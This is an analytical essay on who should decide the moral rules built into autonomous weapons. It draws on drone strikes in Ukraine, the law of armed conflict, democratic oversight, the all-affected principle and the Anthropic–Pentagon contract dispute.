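# Setting the moral rules of autonomous weapons: who should decide, and how many parties could decide together

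## What moral choices an autonomous weapon contains and who makes them today

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The United States Department of Defense defines it in nearly the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons (quoted in Sari, 2026, a working paper). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radio signals, its software compares the readings with a stored description of a kind of target, and a match triggers the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, calls the stored description a target profile. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the main consequence is that the user cannot know in advance whom or what the weapon will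 strike, or exactly when and where.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A land mine that explodes when someone steps on it qualifies, as Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). AI lets a weapon recognise more things and lets an army use it in more places.

Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what the weapon may attack and how much harm to others is acceptable. The weapon's moral framework is the set of prohibitions, priorities and thresholds that govern what it may do, even if nobody involved calls it that. The stakeholders are everyone who makes, orders, uses or pays for the weapon, and everyone it may harm. Most of them currently have no say in the framework.

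### Autonomous weapons in use in late 2026

Navies have used autonomous weapons since at least 1980, when the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, entered service. Sari notes that during an engagement it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result without operator input. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching and able to break off the attack. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led states to ban or restrict them by treaty.

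Some weapons that newspapers call autonomous fall outside the definition. In June 2026 Ukraine announced a combat test of a drone that shoots down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Zavadska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* that the system automates 95 per cent of the interception. But Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, explained in InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) that an operator must first pick the target on a screen and click. The drone then flies out, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, described a Swedish drone that came nearer to real autonomy because it selected its target unaided, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn.

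Two reports from Ukraine go further and describe deaths in which no person chose the final target. In June 2026 Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that drones from a Ukrainian manufacturer had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died. The story is plausible, but it depends on the word of the manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who wants Ukraine to change its rule against full autonomy at the final stage of an attack. By his account in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, his company has not repeated the trial, and the drones had no video feed and no link to anyone. They therefore sent back nothing that could confirm what they hit.

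The second report has better evidence. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times concluded that AI alone had guided the drone that killed them, based on evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators that Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The drone carried a camera but no antenna, and flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside it was an Nvidia minicomputer holding terrain images and code. The experts said the code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe that an operator programmed the flight to the petrol station and that the software then selected something to hit there, such as a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that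 experts think these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop.

The drone's software most likely selected the target, but the public evidence does not prove it. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody steered the drone at the end, but a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either. Showing that software chose the target depends on the code, and the public relies on officials from a country at war with the drone's owner for information about that code. The Times's reporters photographed the minicomputers in two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal strike.

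Both reports appeared after the ICRC had said that autonomous weapons were currently used against objects, not persons. That is probably still true of most such weapons in service. Machine vision has so far worked at scale only in the last stage of an attack, where it locks on to a target that an operator has already chosen. The Russian and Ukrainian armies are still experimenting with autonomy beyond that stage. Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, while Ukraine runs its own tests in Crimea. The minicomputers cost only a few hundred dollars each, and small groups now try to build the software. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that in September the American AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted a Russian group that was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to build a fully autonomous swarm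 of attack drones.

### The choices inside one armed drone

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition to use against enemy armour. This is a drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives on it and explodes. States publish little about who makes which decisions about such a drone, but the usual pattern in arms procurement is clear enough, though it varies somewhat from country to country.

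The ministry of defence normally fixes the target classes when it writes the requirement. It might specify tanks, military vehicles more broadly, or even people carrying rifles. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, from objects that become military only through their use, purpose or location. A tank remains a military object, but a utility truck borrowed by soldiers looks like one carrying a fleeing family. For this reason the ICRC wants autonomous weapons limited to targeting objects that are military by nature, and a complete ban on those that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the draft text then under discussion at the UN talks contained neither rule.

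Engineers at the manufacturer choose the training data, the labelled images from which the software learns what a tank looks like. Their choice determines which mistakes the drone will make. If few of the images show tractors in snow, farmers in winter bear a risk that nobody decided to impose on them. If the account of the Zaporizhzhia drone is right, somebody had collected pictures of propane tanks, or of similar containers, well before July.

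The next choice is the confidence threshold, which is how sure the system must be of an identification before it may act. Engineers usually propose a value after testing, and the ministry may write a maximum error rate into the contract. Suppose there are 10 tanks and 200 tractors in the area. At a strict setting, the drone recognises 7 of the tanks and mistakes 1 tractor for a tank. At a looser setting, it recognises 9 tanks and mistakes 10 tractors. Engineers can measure this difference by testing, but no test can establish whether recognising two more tanks justifies mistaking nine more tractors for tanks. An engineer who picks the default setting is therefore making a moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

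Ministries and senior commanders, advised by military lawyers, usually decide how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. They do this in the rules of engagement, a state's orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. For an ordinary air strike, staff can estimate how many civilians will die and refer the decision to a higher officer if the number is too large. A drone operating on its own needs a substitute, such as a rule against diving when it detects people within a certain distance. A drone that cannot detect bystanders at all also has a moral choice built in, because their presence does not affect what it does once it is in the air.

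The mission commander sets the limits of area and time, within what the battery and software allow. These limits matter a great deal morally, because a weapon with a crude target profile is far less dangerous for twenty minutes over an empty minefield than for six hours over a town. According to the manufacturer, the area was the only instruction given in the Bakhmut test. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

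Ministry policy determines whether a person must confirm a strike, but engineers decide what the drone does when that person cannot answer. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links, and a drone that loses its link can turn back, crash harmlessly or carry on with the attack. If its software makes it carry on, a rule that requires confirmation has little effect.

The last choice is whether the drone records its sensor data, its classifications and its confidence in them. Procurement officers and engineers make this choice together, weighing storage and encryption against weight and cost. Without a record, nobody can investigate a bad strike. Much of what the public knows about the Zaporizhzhia drone comes from a memory module that its makers left unencrypted, not from a system of accountability.

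The commander, who will have to answer for the attack, decides whether to launch the weapon, where it operates and for how long. Other people made most of the remaining choices months earlier, and the commander may never learn what those choices were.

### What the law requires and what it leaves open

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to these choices and sets three basic duties for attackers. Distinction allows them to target only combatants and military objects, never civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

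Another check is the legal review before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether they can use a new weapon lawfully. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the findings. Military lawyers mostly enter the process at this review, when the target classes and training data are already in place.

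None of these rules contains a number. The treaty does not define "excessive", and states disagree over whether to measure the military advantage of each strike or of the attack as a whole. Engineers also have no agreed sign of surrender to encode, since France and Belgium take a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to talk. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy is, for that time, a lawful target, though the two thefts would look the same on camera. The ICRC holds that no formula can capture such distinctions, so when commanders activate a weapon they must judge every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its use. They can do that only if the area is small, the period is short and there are few kinds of target.

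That is the ICRC's reading, and parts of it are disputed. For example, lawyers disagree on whether an attack begins when a person activates the weapon or when something triggers the strike. The law limits how a machine can be instructed to apply "excessive" and "feasible", but it doesn't supply the instructions. Even those who think existing law is sufficient accept that somebody has to write them.

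Since 2014, states have discussed two broad ideas for governing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The first, meaningful human control, requires that people understand and influence an attack enough to answer for it. States disagree about what this means in practice. The United States speaks of "appropriate levels" of human judgement, while France maintains that a human must stay in the decision-making loop, as Al-Monitor reports. A weapon could satisfy the American wording and fail the French one. The second idea, the much older Martens clause, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. It is clearly relevant to a new kind of weapon, but it does not specify whose conscience counts or how to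 determine what that conscience dictates.

### The main moral positions

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the argument from human dignity to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He argued that a machine has neither morality nor mortality, and so should not hold power over human life. On this view, the way the machine kills is wrong, because nobody has weighed this particular person's death and the victim is only a set of readings that matched a profile. The argument covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and better accuracy does not answer it. It leads to an absolute prohibition that no expected benefit can outweigh. Critics reply that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either. Heyns's defenders can answer that a gunner chose to fire at something in particular, though in long-range bombardment that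 difference is sometimes small.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that human soldiers kill out of fear, anger and revenge, and misread what they see under stress. A machine has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire until its target was certain. Arkin argued that if such a weapon ever spared more civilians than soldiers do, using it might become a moral obligation. He has always said that this argument is conditional, and he has supported a moratorium until the technology meets that standard. Nothing in the two Ukrainian reports suggests that it does, but they are limited evidence, because a drone ordered to destroy everything in a field does not show how a weapon built for restraint would perform.

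Another concern is that some person must be answerable for each death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon, neither the programmer nor the commander could fairly be blamed, and blaming the machine would be meaningless. Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises this concern about Zaporizhzhia, writing, "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim." Intent matters in international criminal law, and a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably behind enemy lines is unlikely to be prosecuted. The same article reports the opposing view, that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for what follows. The ICRC also insists that the decision to attack is always a human one. That settles who ought to answer, but it is less clear that an officer could justly be punished for a threshold that an engineer chose and the officer never saw. People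 who want someone to be answerable for each death need not reject every autonomous weapon, but they will want narrow limits on how such weapons are used and a record that investigators can read.

States also owe something to their own soldiers and citizens. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser, writing about remotely piloted aircraft, argued that it is wrong to expose a soldier to needless risk. Ukraine faces a larger army, so it has pressing reasons to apply this argument to machines that need no pilot. Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed in July, has since launched an "Army of Robots" that aims to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). The argument is strongest for weapons like the Shahed interceptor, which protects a city and destroys only a machine. It is weaker for a drone that hunts people,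 because a state's duty to its own side does not cancel its duties to civilians on the other side, who had no say in how much of the risk is shifted to them.

By Arkin's argument, the ministry should keep improving the threshold until the drone outperforms a soldier, while for Heyns no threshold could make it acceptable to aim the drone at people. Who should have authority over which choices? How could people agree on one set of rules when some of them hold that the weapon should not exist? And what would bind a ministry, a manufacturer and a commander to those rules once a war was going badly?

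## Whether the state should decide alone

Governments already hold most of the formal authority over what an autonomous weapon may do. There are good reasons to keep it that way, and anyone who argues otherwise has to address them first.

### The case for the state

Someone has to decide how often a drone may mistake a tractor for a tank, and in a democracy voters can remove a government that decides badly. Engineers and campaigners have no mandate from voters. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues more generally that law has authority because a political community is its author, so rules with large public consequences should be made in public forums, not in firms. The paper is about civilian AI, but the argument is stronger for weapons, because the use of force is the power that citizens most clearly reserve for the state. Some prominent critics of the AI industry agree. In February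 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute asked lawmakers to set red lines, because basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

Elected leaders also command the armed forces, through a single line of authority that runs from the minister to the officer who launches the drone. If an outside council could alter the target classes, the officer would answer to two authorities, and voters would not know whom to blame for a bad strike. President Zelensky could dismiss Fedorov as defence minister in July, but it would be much harder to dismiss a council drawn from a dozen organisations.

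States are the parties to the Geneva Conventions, so they carry the legal duties and answer for breaches. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out that under the rules on state responsibility, anything a state's organ does counts as an act of the state. They are writing about autonomous cyber weapons, but the same rule applies to drones. If an army fields the weapon, the state is responsible whether a person or software picked the target. State responsibility matters because individual commanders are hard to convict. In 2004 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that a commander's knowledge of some risk of crimes was not enough to convict. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a broader standard, but a commander may have no warning before a machine does harm.

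Finally, a state can enforce its rules, for example by court-martialing an officer or refusing delivery of a drone that fails its tests. A body that cannot enforce the rules it writes could even make things worse, because its good reputation could make a weapon seem more acceptable without changing the weapon.

### Five objections

Nobody should be the only judge of a dispute they are part of. A state at war is a party to the conflict, so it should not be the only judge of what its weapons may do. Yet it carries out the legal review of those weapons itself. Malik and colleagues note that no state has published a legal review of an AI-driven cyber weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how strict such reviews are.

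The best reply is that a state is made up of many people who can disagree. Military lawyers can advise against a weapon, and courts and legislatures can sometimes stop one. Governments also know that an enemy may copy whatever they build. But these lawyers, judges and legislators all belong to the side that wants to win, and the fear of being copied does little to restrain a government whose enemy cannot build the weapon. So the objection still holds, and it supports a check by somebody outside the ministry, who need not have written the rules.

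**The people at risk usually have no vote.** An electoral mandate can justify a government in imposing risks on people who can vote it out. But the people an autonomous weapon is most likely to kill are usually foreigners, who cannot, so the mandate does not justify the risks imposed on them. The student who died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example, had no vote in Russia. A defending army, however, often fights among its own citizens, and the drones in the Bakhmut test flew over Ukrainian land.

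Defenders of letting the state decide alone answer that foreigners never depended on the attacking state's elections for protection, because the law of war protects them and their own government can speak for them. This is a good answer where the law is definite, as it is about wounded soldiers, but a poor one on how confident a weapon must be about a target before it fires. The law sets no threshold for that, so the attacking state chooses its own.

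Victims can do little afterwards either. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, said in Davey's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (2016) that the American military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but that a person wrongly targeted by the system would have "no real legal recourse". This is compatible with what Malik and colleagues say about state responsibility, because one state normally owes that responsibility to another. A bereaved family has to hope that its own government will press the claim. This is the most serious objection to exclusive state authority, and better government at home would not remove it.

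Elections give voters little control over the target profiles and thresholds of autonomous weapons, because states classify them and voters can punish a government only for what they find out. The secrecy is often justified, since an enemy who knew what a drone ignores would disguise its vehicles to match.

Malik and colleagues examined whether legislators with security clearance can scrutinise secret operations on the public's behalf. They read the laws that govern six oversight bodies, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and asked whether each could lawfully receive a report on an autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its authorisation. Five of the six have some legal access to secret material, but at most one, the pair of American congressional intelligence committees, could receive the report, and only for covert action, not for operations under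 military command. Australian law bars the committee from examining particular operations. In Britain the committee can examine an operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is over, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the executive. The German committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. Malik and colleagues think legislators got access to secrets in exchange for promising to leave live operations alone.

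They did the legal coding themselves, though three separate runs of a language model produced the same count of one. A bigger limitation is that they asked about operations in progress, and most of a weapon's moral framework exists long before any operation. In peacetime a legislature could examine the target classes, the default threshold and the rule for a lost radio link without learning where anyone planned to use the drone. There are precedents for scrutiny even of live operations. A Canadian minister may block a review while an operation is running, but has to give reasons and lift the block when it ends. American law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 48 hours of certain operations to kill or capture named people. Secrecy is a reason to hold the scrutiny in private. It counts heavily against present arrangements, but a state could meet most of the objection by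 changing its own statutes.

**Many states are not democracies.** The argument from a mandate works only for governments that voters can remove. Many states that build or buy autonomous weapons have no such government, so a mandate cannot give them the right to decide alone. The usual reply is that the law of war binds all states equally, however their rulers came to power, and that a rule that left out Russia would not protect people in Zaporizhzhia from Russian weapons. This shows that the rules must bind every state, but not that an unelected government has the standing to write them by itself. The objection therefore stands, but it applies only to the argument from a mandate, not to those from command, legal duty and enforcement.

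Democracies, too, can act without legislative review. Malik and colleagues looked back at three cyber operations: Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel built; NotPetya, Russian malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. They report that no legislature reviewed any of the three beforehand. Mor (2016), in *War and Democratic Decision Making*, finds surprisingly little agreement, in theory or in practice, on which body in a democracy should make decisions about war.

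**Governments can change the rules quietly.** A minister can revise a policy with a signature, and an engineer can change a threshold in a software update. The main American rules on autonomous weapons, for instance, are in a directive that the Department of Defense can rewrite itself. A rule protects people only if the government cannot drop it unnoticed, so people outside the government cannot rely on a rule that the government controls alone.

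A government can also make a rule meaningless by how it defines the terms. Williams (2015), in *Democracy and Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, records that in 2011 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understood a situation as well as a human does. No existing machine met that definition, although the Pentagon's covered the Phalanx gun. A promise never to use autonomous weapons in the British sense would not have required the ministry to give up any existing weapon.

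Ministers can reply that an enemy changes its tactics from week to week, and that a government may need to tighten a rule as fast as it relaxes one. This justifies changing rules quickly, but not secretly. A legislature could put the main prohibitions into statute and require a public log of amendments, as *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends for civilian models. The objection stands until a state passes such a law, which would answer most of it.

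### Making the state more democratic

One response to these problems is to leave the decision with the state and give citizens more control over it. John Williams, who teaches international relations at Durham University, argues that public debate has focused on two moments, the start of a war and the engagement of a target. Both come from the just war tradition, the body of thought about when war is justified and how it may be fought. Williams thinks these are the wrong points at which to concentrate control, because fast machines will have acted before anybody can step in, and a degree of autonomy that is harmless on the high seas may be disastrous in a city. He argues that democracies should settle earlier questions, such as which missions suit these weapons and whether to accept a tactical disadvantage to keep war accountable. He hopes this debate might in time shape the habits of soldiers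 and engineers, and perhaps create a taboo at least as effective as a legal ban.

Williams is right that the important choices come early, but does not explain who would convene the debate, what would happen if people kept disagreeing, or how the result would reach a ministry. Williams also calls positions simply for or against the weapons a poor basis for policy, which comes close to dismissing Heyns's view before the debate begins. The debate would take place mainly in the democracies that build the weapons, and would not include the people the weapons might be used against.

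A later proposal, the Democratic Offset, is named after a Pentagon strategy of 2014 to 2018 that sought a technological lead over China and Russia. It argues that democracies can get a military edge from their habit of disagreement if they build contestation, deliberation and participation into military AI. Software could warn an officer that an order looked unlawful, or refuse to carry it out. Soldiers could also overrule the software, much as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a satellite system wrongly reported an American missile attack. Developers would consult the people with a stake in the system and offer at least one other way of representing the same data, so that nobody treated one model of a "combatant" as the truth. Citizens would help with defence, for example by analysing public satellite images or flying civilian drones.

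The proposal's best point is that human control depends on the society around the weapon as well as on the weapon, because a person who must approve every strike is a weak safeguard in an army that severely punishes refusal. The military advantage is much less certain, and the author admits that the idea is philosophical speculation that researchers still have to test. Military advantage is also a fragile reason to protect dissent, since a general who found that dissent slowed the drones could use the same reasoning to get rid of it. Much of the consultation would have to stay out of public view, and civilians who fly drones for an army can lose their legal protection from attack. The author also rejects common ethical standards with authoritarian governments, but offers people living under those governments no other way to be heard.

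Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued at the CCW's 2016 meeting of experts that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. The law defines a civilian essentially as somebody who is not a combatant, and nobody can turn that definition into code. In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she asks more broadly why meaningful human control should begin only after a war has started.

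Suchman wants democratic control over whether to fight at all, so that "those in whose names war is perpetuated would have the governing voice". Her example is Iraq. In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates before a possible vote on the invasion. The British government charged Gun, then dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to put the legality of the war on trial. By then the invasion had gone ahead, despite enormous protests around the world.

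The leak is good evidence of how little the public may know when its government chooses war. It is weaker evidence that democratic control would have prevented the Iraq war, because Congress authorised the invasion in October 2002 and the House of Commons voted for it the following March. Suchman could fairly answer that both relied on false claims about Iraq's weapons, but she does not describe an institution that would have done better. Control over the start of a war also would not settle how the weapons behave in it, since even a country fighting a lawful war of defence has to decide what its drones may hit. Her proposal gives control to the citizens of the country that is fighting, so Iraqis would have had none.

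### Whether everyone affected should have a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it, including people outside the state that makes it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces it to a maxim of Roman private law that what touches all must be approved by all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea its modern form in 1970 and immediately saw the difficulty of deciding how far it extends. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, retell his story of a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

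The philosopher Robert Goodin takes seriously the suggestion that foreigners might vote on a state's policies. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he argues that voting by territory made sense when people's choices mostly affected their neighbours. States' actions now affect people far away, and Goodin counts war among the policies that affect foreigners directly. If only some of a state's laws affect foreigners enough, they might vote on those laws alone. By this reasoning, a Ukrainian near the front should have a vote on Russia's target classes, and a Russian who lives beside an oil refinery should have a vote on Ukraine's.

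A rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to the people a law binds. A target profile does not order anyone to do anything, so on a strict reading enemy civilians get no say in it, except perhaps under occupation, where they have to obey the occupier. It would be strange for an army to owe a say to the people it commands but not to the people it may kill. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024, *Enfranchising all subjected*) find serious difficulties even in the best version of the principle, and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

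Enemy civilians therefore have a claim, but the principle seems to give one to the enemy's soldiers and government as well. Some versions of the principle give people influence in proportion to what they stand to lose, so a soldier targeted by a drone would have more influence than almost anyone else. An enemy government would use its say to forbid whatever was effective against it.

The solution is to ask which interests count. Fung and Gray describe narrower versions that cover only fundamental interests or matters of justice. A civilian's interest in staying alive and a soldier's interest in being able to surrender both qualify, but a government's interest in winning does not. The government may still claim to speak for its civilians, which is believable if they elected it and can criticise it, but much less believable otherwise. Hostile governments do take part in treaty talks, and have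 a veto at the UN talks, but that is because a treaty binds only the states that accept it.

It is more reasonable to expect a state to consult outsiders about its weapons in peacetime, when states write many of these rules, than during a war. It would be absurd to expect Kyiv to consult Moscow about its drones while the two are fighting. In peacetime, nobody yet knows which civilians the weapon will fly over, and a ministry can listen to people who have lived under drones in other wars.

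Other philosophers whom Fung and Gray discuss doubt that the principle can settle who decides. Anna Stilz argues that votes protect important interests poorly, because a minority can lose, and that outsiders' votes can undermine a people's right to govern itself. Laura Valentini accepts that decision-makers should nearly always take the affected interests into account, but denies that this establishes who is entitled to decide. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks that the content of the decision matters more than who takes part in it. These objections are strong in the case of weapons. A village of 300 people would gain far more from a rule that no drone may attack anything inside the village than from 300 votes in a country of 140 million.

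### Being heard and sharing the decision

Critics of exclusive state authority often conflate two conclusions. One is that the state must listen to other people before it decides. The other is that those people must share the decision, so that on some matters the state cannot act without their agreement.

A British inquiry shows that a state can hear its critics and still decide alone. In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), it heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, including one from Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on military drones. The defence ministry claimed to welcome transparency and challenge, but the committee said "we have not found this yet to be the case". UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution* records that the committee also told the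 government to seek democratic endorsement for autonomous weapons and give Parliament a larger role in decisions about them. Ministers replied to the committee's 36 conclusions and recommendations in February 2024, in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reports that they said they had already committed to human control. The critics got a hearing and a public answer, which is worth having, but none of them could make the government change a rule.

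The case for hearing other people justifies giving them a share of the decision only if the government is likely to ignore what they say, and if they are less partial than the government and able to answer for the result. Governments often do ignore what they hear, but not every critic is impartial or accountable. Carol Gould, another philosopher in Fung and Gray's collection, holds that outsiders whom a decision affects deserve democratic input, though not necessarily equal rights of participation. That seems right for enemy civilians, because nobody could organise their vote during a war, and the people who offer to speak for them may have their own aims.

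A hearing does not cure the bias of a state that judges its own weapons, because the state can listen to everyone and then rule as before. To correct that bias, someone outside the ministry needs the power to refuse a weapon, at least when it breaks a rule the state has published. This would give the outsider a real but limited share of the decision, since the state would still write most of the rules, command the force and answer for its actions. A manufacturer already has a power of refusal, though nobody elected it, because it can decline to build the weapon.

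## Whether the manufacturer should decide alone

Some AI companies prohibit certain uses of their products in their contracts. In 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts because it insisted on two such prohibitions.

### The case for the manufacturer

The people who built a system usually know best where it fails. This matters more for AI than for a rifle, because nobody can read a large model's code and tell what it will do. A commander who does not know about a model's failures cannot take the precautions that the law of war requires. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limits to the Pentagon in a January 2026 email, he wrote that they came from the company's "understanding of how these particular models behave". Judge Rita Lin quotes the email in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026),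 which gives a detailed account of the dispute that followed.

But an army has its own knowledge. Lin found that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Anthropic model themselves before using it. Officers also know the terrain, the enemy's decoys and what will happen to their troops if they hold fire. A manufacturer's technical knowledge gives it good grounds for calling a product unready and a duty to warn the buyer, but no special authority to decide how much risk bystanders should bear.

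A second argument comes from conscience. Many democracies let conscripts refuse to carry weapons, and it would be odd to give engineers less freedom than conscripts. The people who run a company and work in it have consciences, even though the company itself does not. A government's mandate to command soldiers does not oblige these civilians to arm them. But conscience only justifies refusing one's own work. An engineer may refuse to train target-recognition software, but this gives them no say over software that somebody else trains.

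Manufacturers also cannot avoid moral choices by promising to leave them to the customer, because every drone ships with default settings that a busy ministry may never change. The company should at least think about those defaults and tell the ministry what they are.

### The case against

A state's citizens have no vote in the company that supplies its weapons, and the foreign civilians whom the state attacks have no vote in either the company or the state. Shareholders can replace the company's management, but they have no better claim than anyone else to decide whom a weapon may kill.

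Companies also need to make money, which usually means selling but occasionally means refusing. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract that Anthropic had turned down, some ChatGPT users moved to Anthropic's Claude and pushed it to the top of Apple's App Store. Anthropic claims the government's reaction cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), so it would be unfair to conclude that the company refused for publicity. But a company may abandon a rule that depends on its finances after a bad year or under a new chief executive.

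A company also doesn't need anyone's permission to change its rules. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase without drawing attention to the change. If a company keeps its restrictions, a rival can take the work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". A refusal can still delay an army, particularly if the company's product is much better than its rivals'.

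People harmed by a weapon have little hope of successfully suing its maker. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In Koohi v. United States (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities and the judges thought that allowing claims against the manufacturers would defeat that law's purpose. The families received compensation through a settlement between the United States and Iran in 1996.

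The Supreme Court has separately protected contractors that build to precise specifications the government has approved, provided they warn of dangers they know about. A manufacturer that wrote its own moral rules might lose that defence, but the bar on claims arising from combat would remain. The manufacturer would then have more power over the people at risk but no greater legal liability to them.

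### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Claude is a general-purpose language model that answers questions, writes software and can carry out tasks with little supervision. It is a different kind of system from the small image-recognition programs that guide most attack drones, but a military could use it to plan operations or choose targets for other machines. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024.

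Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always excluded two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Officials did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. They gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

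That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in every AI contract.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon got worse after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic gave the court media reports that identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might stop its software from working. Amodei told them the company did not object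 to Claude's use in the operation.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

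Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought today's models were too unreliable to run them, and he said the necessary oversight was missing. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

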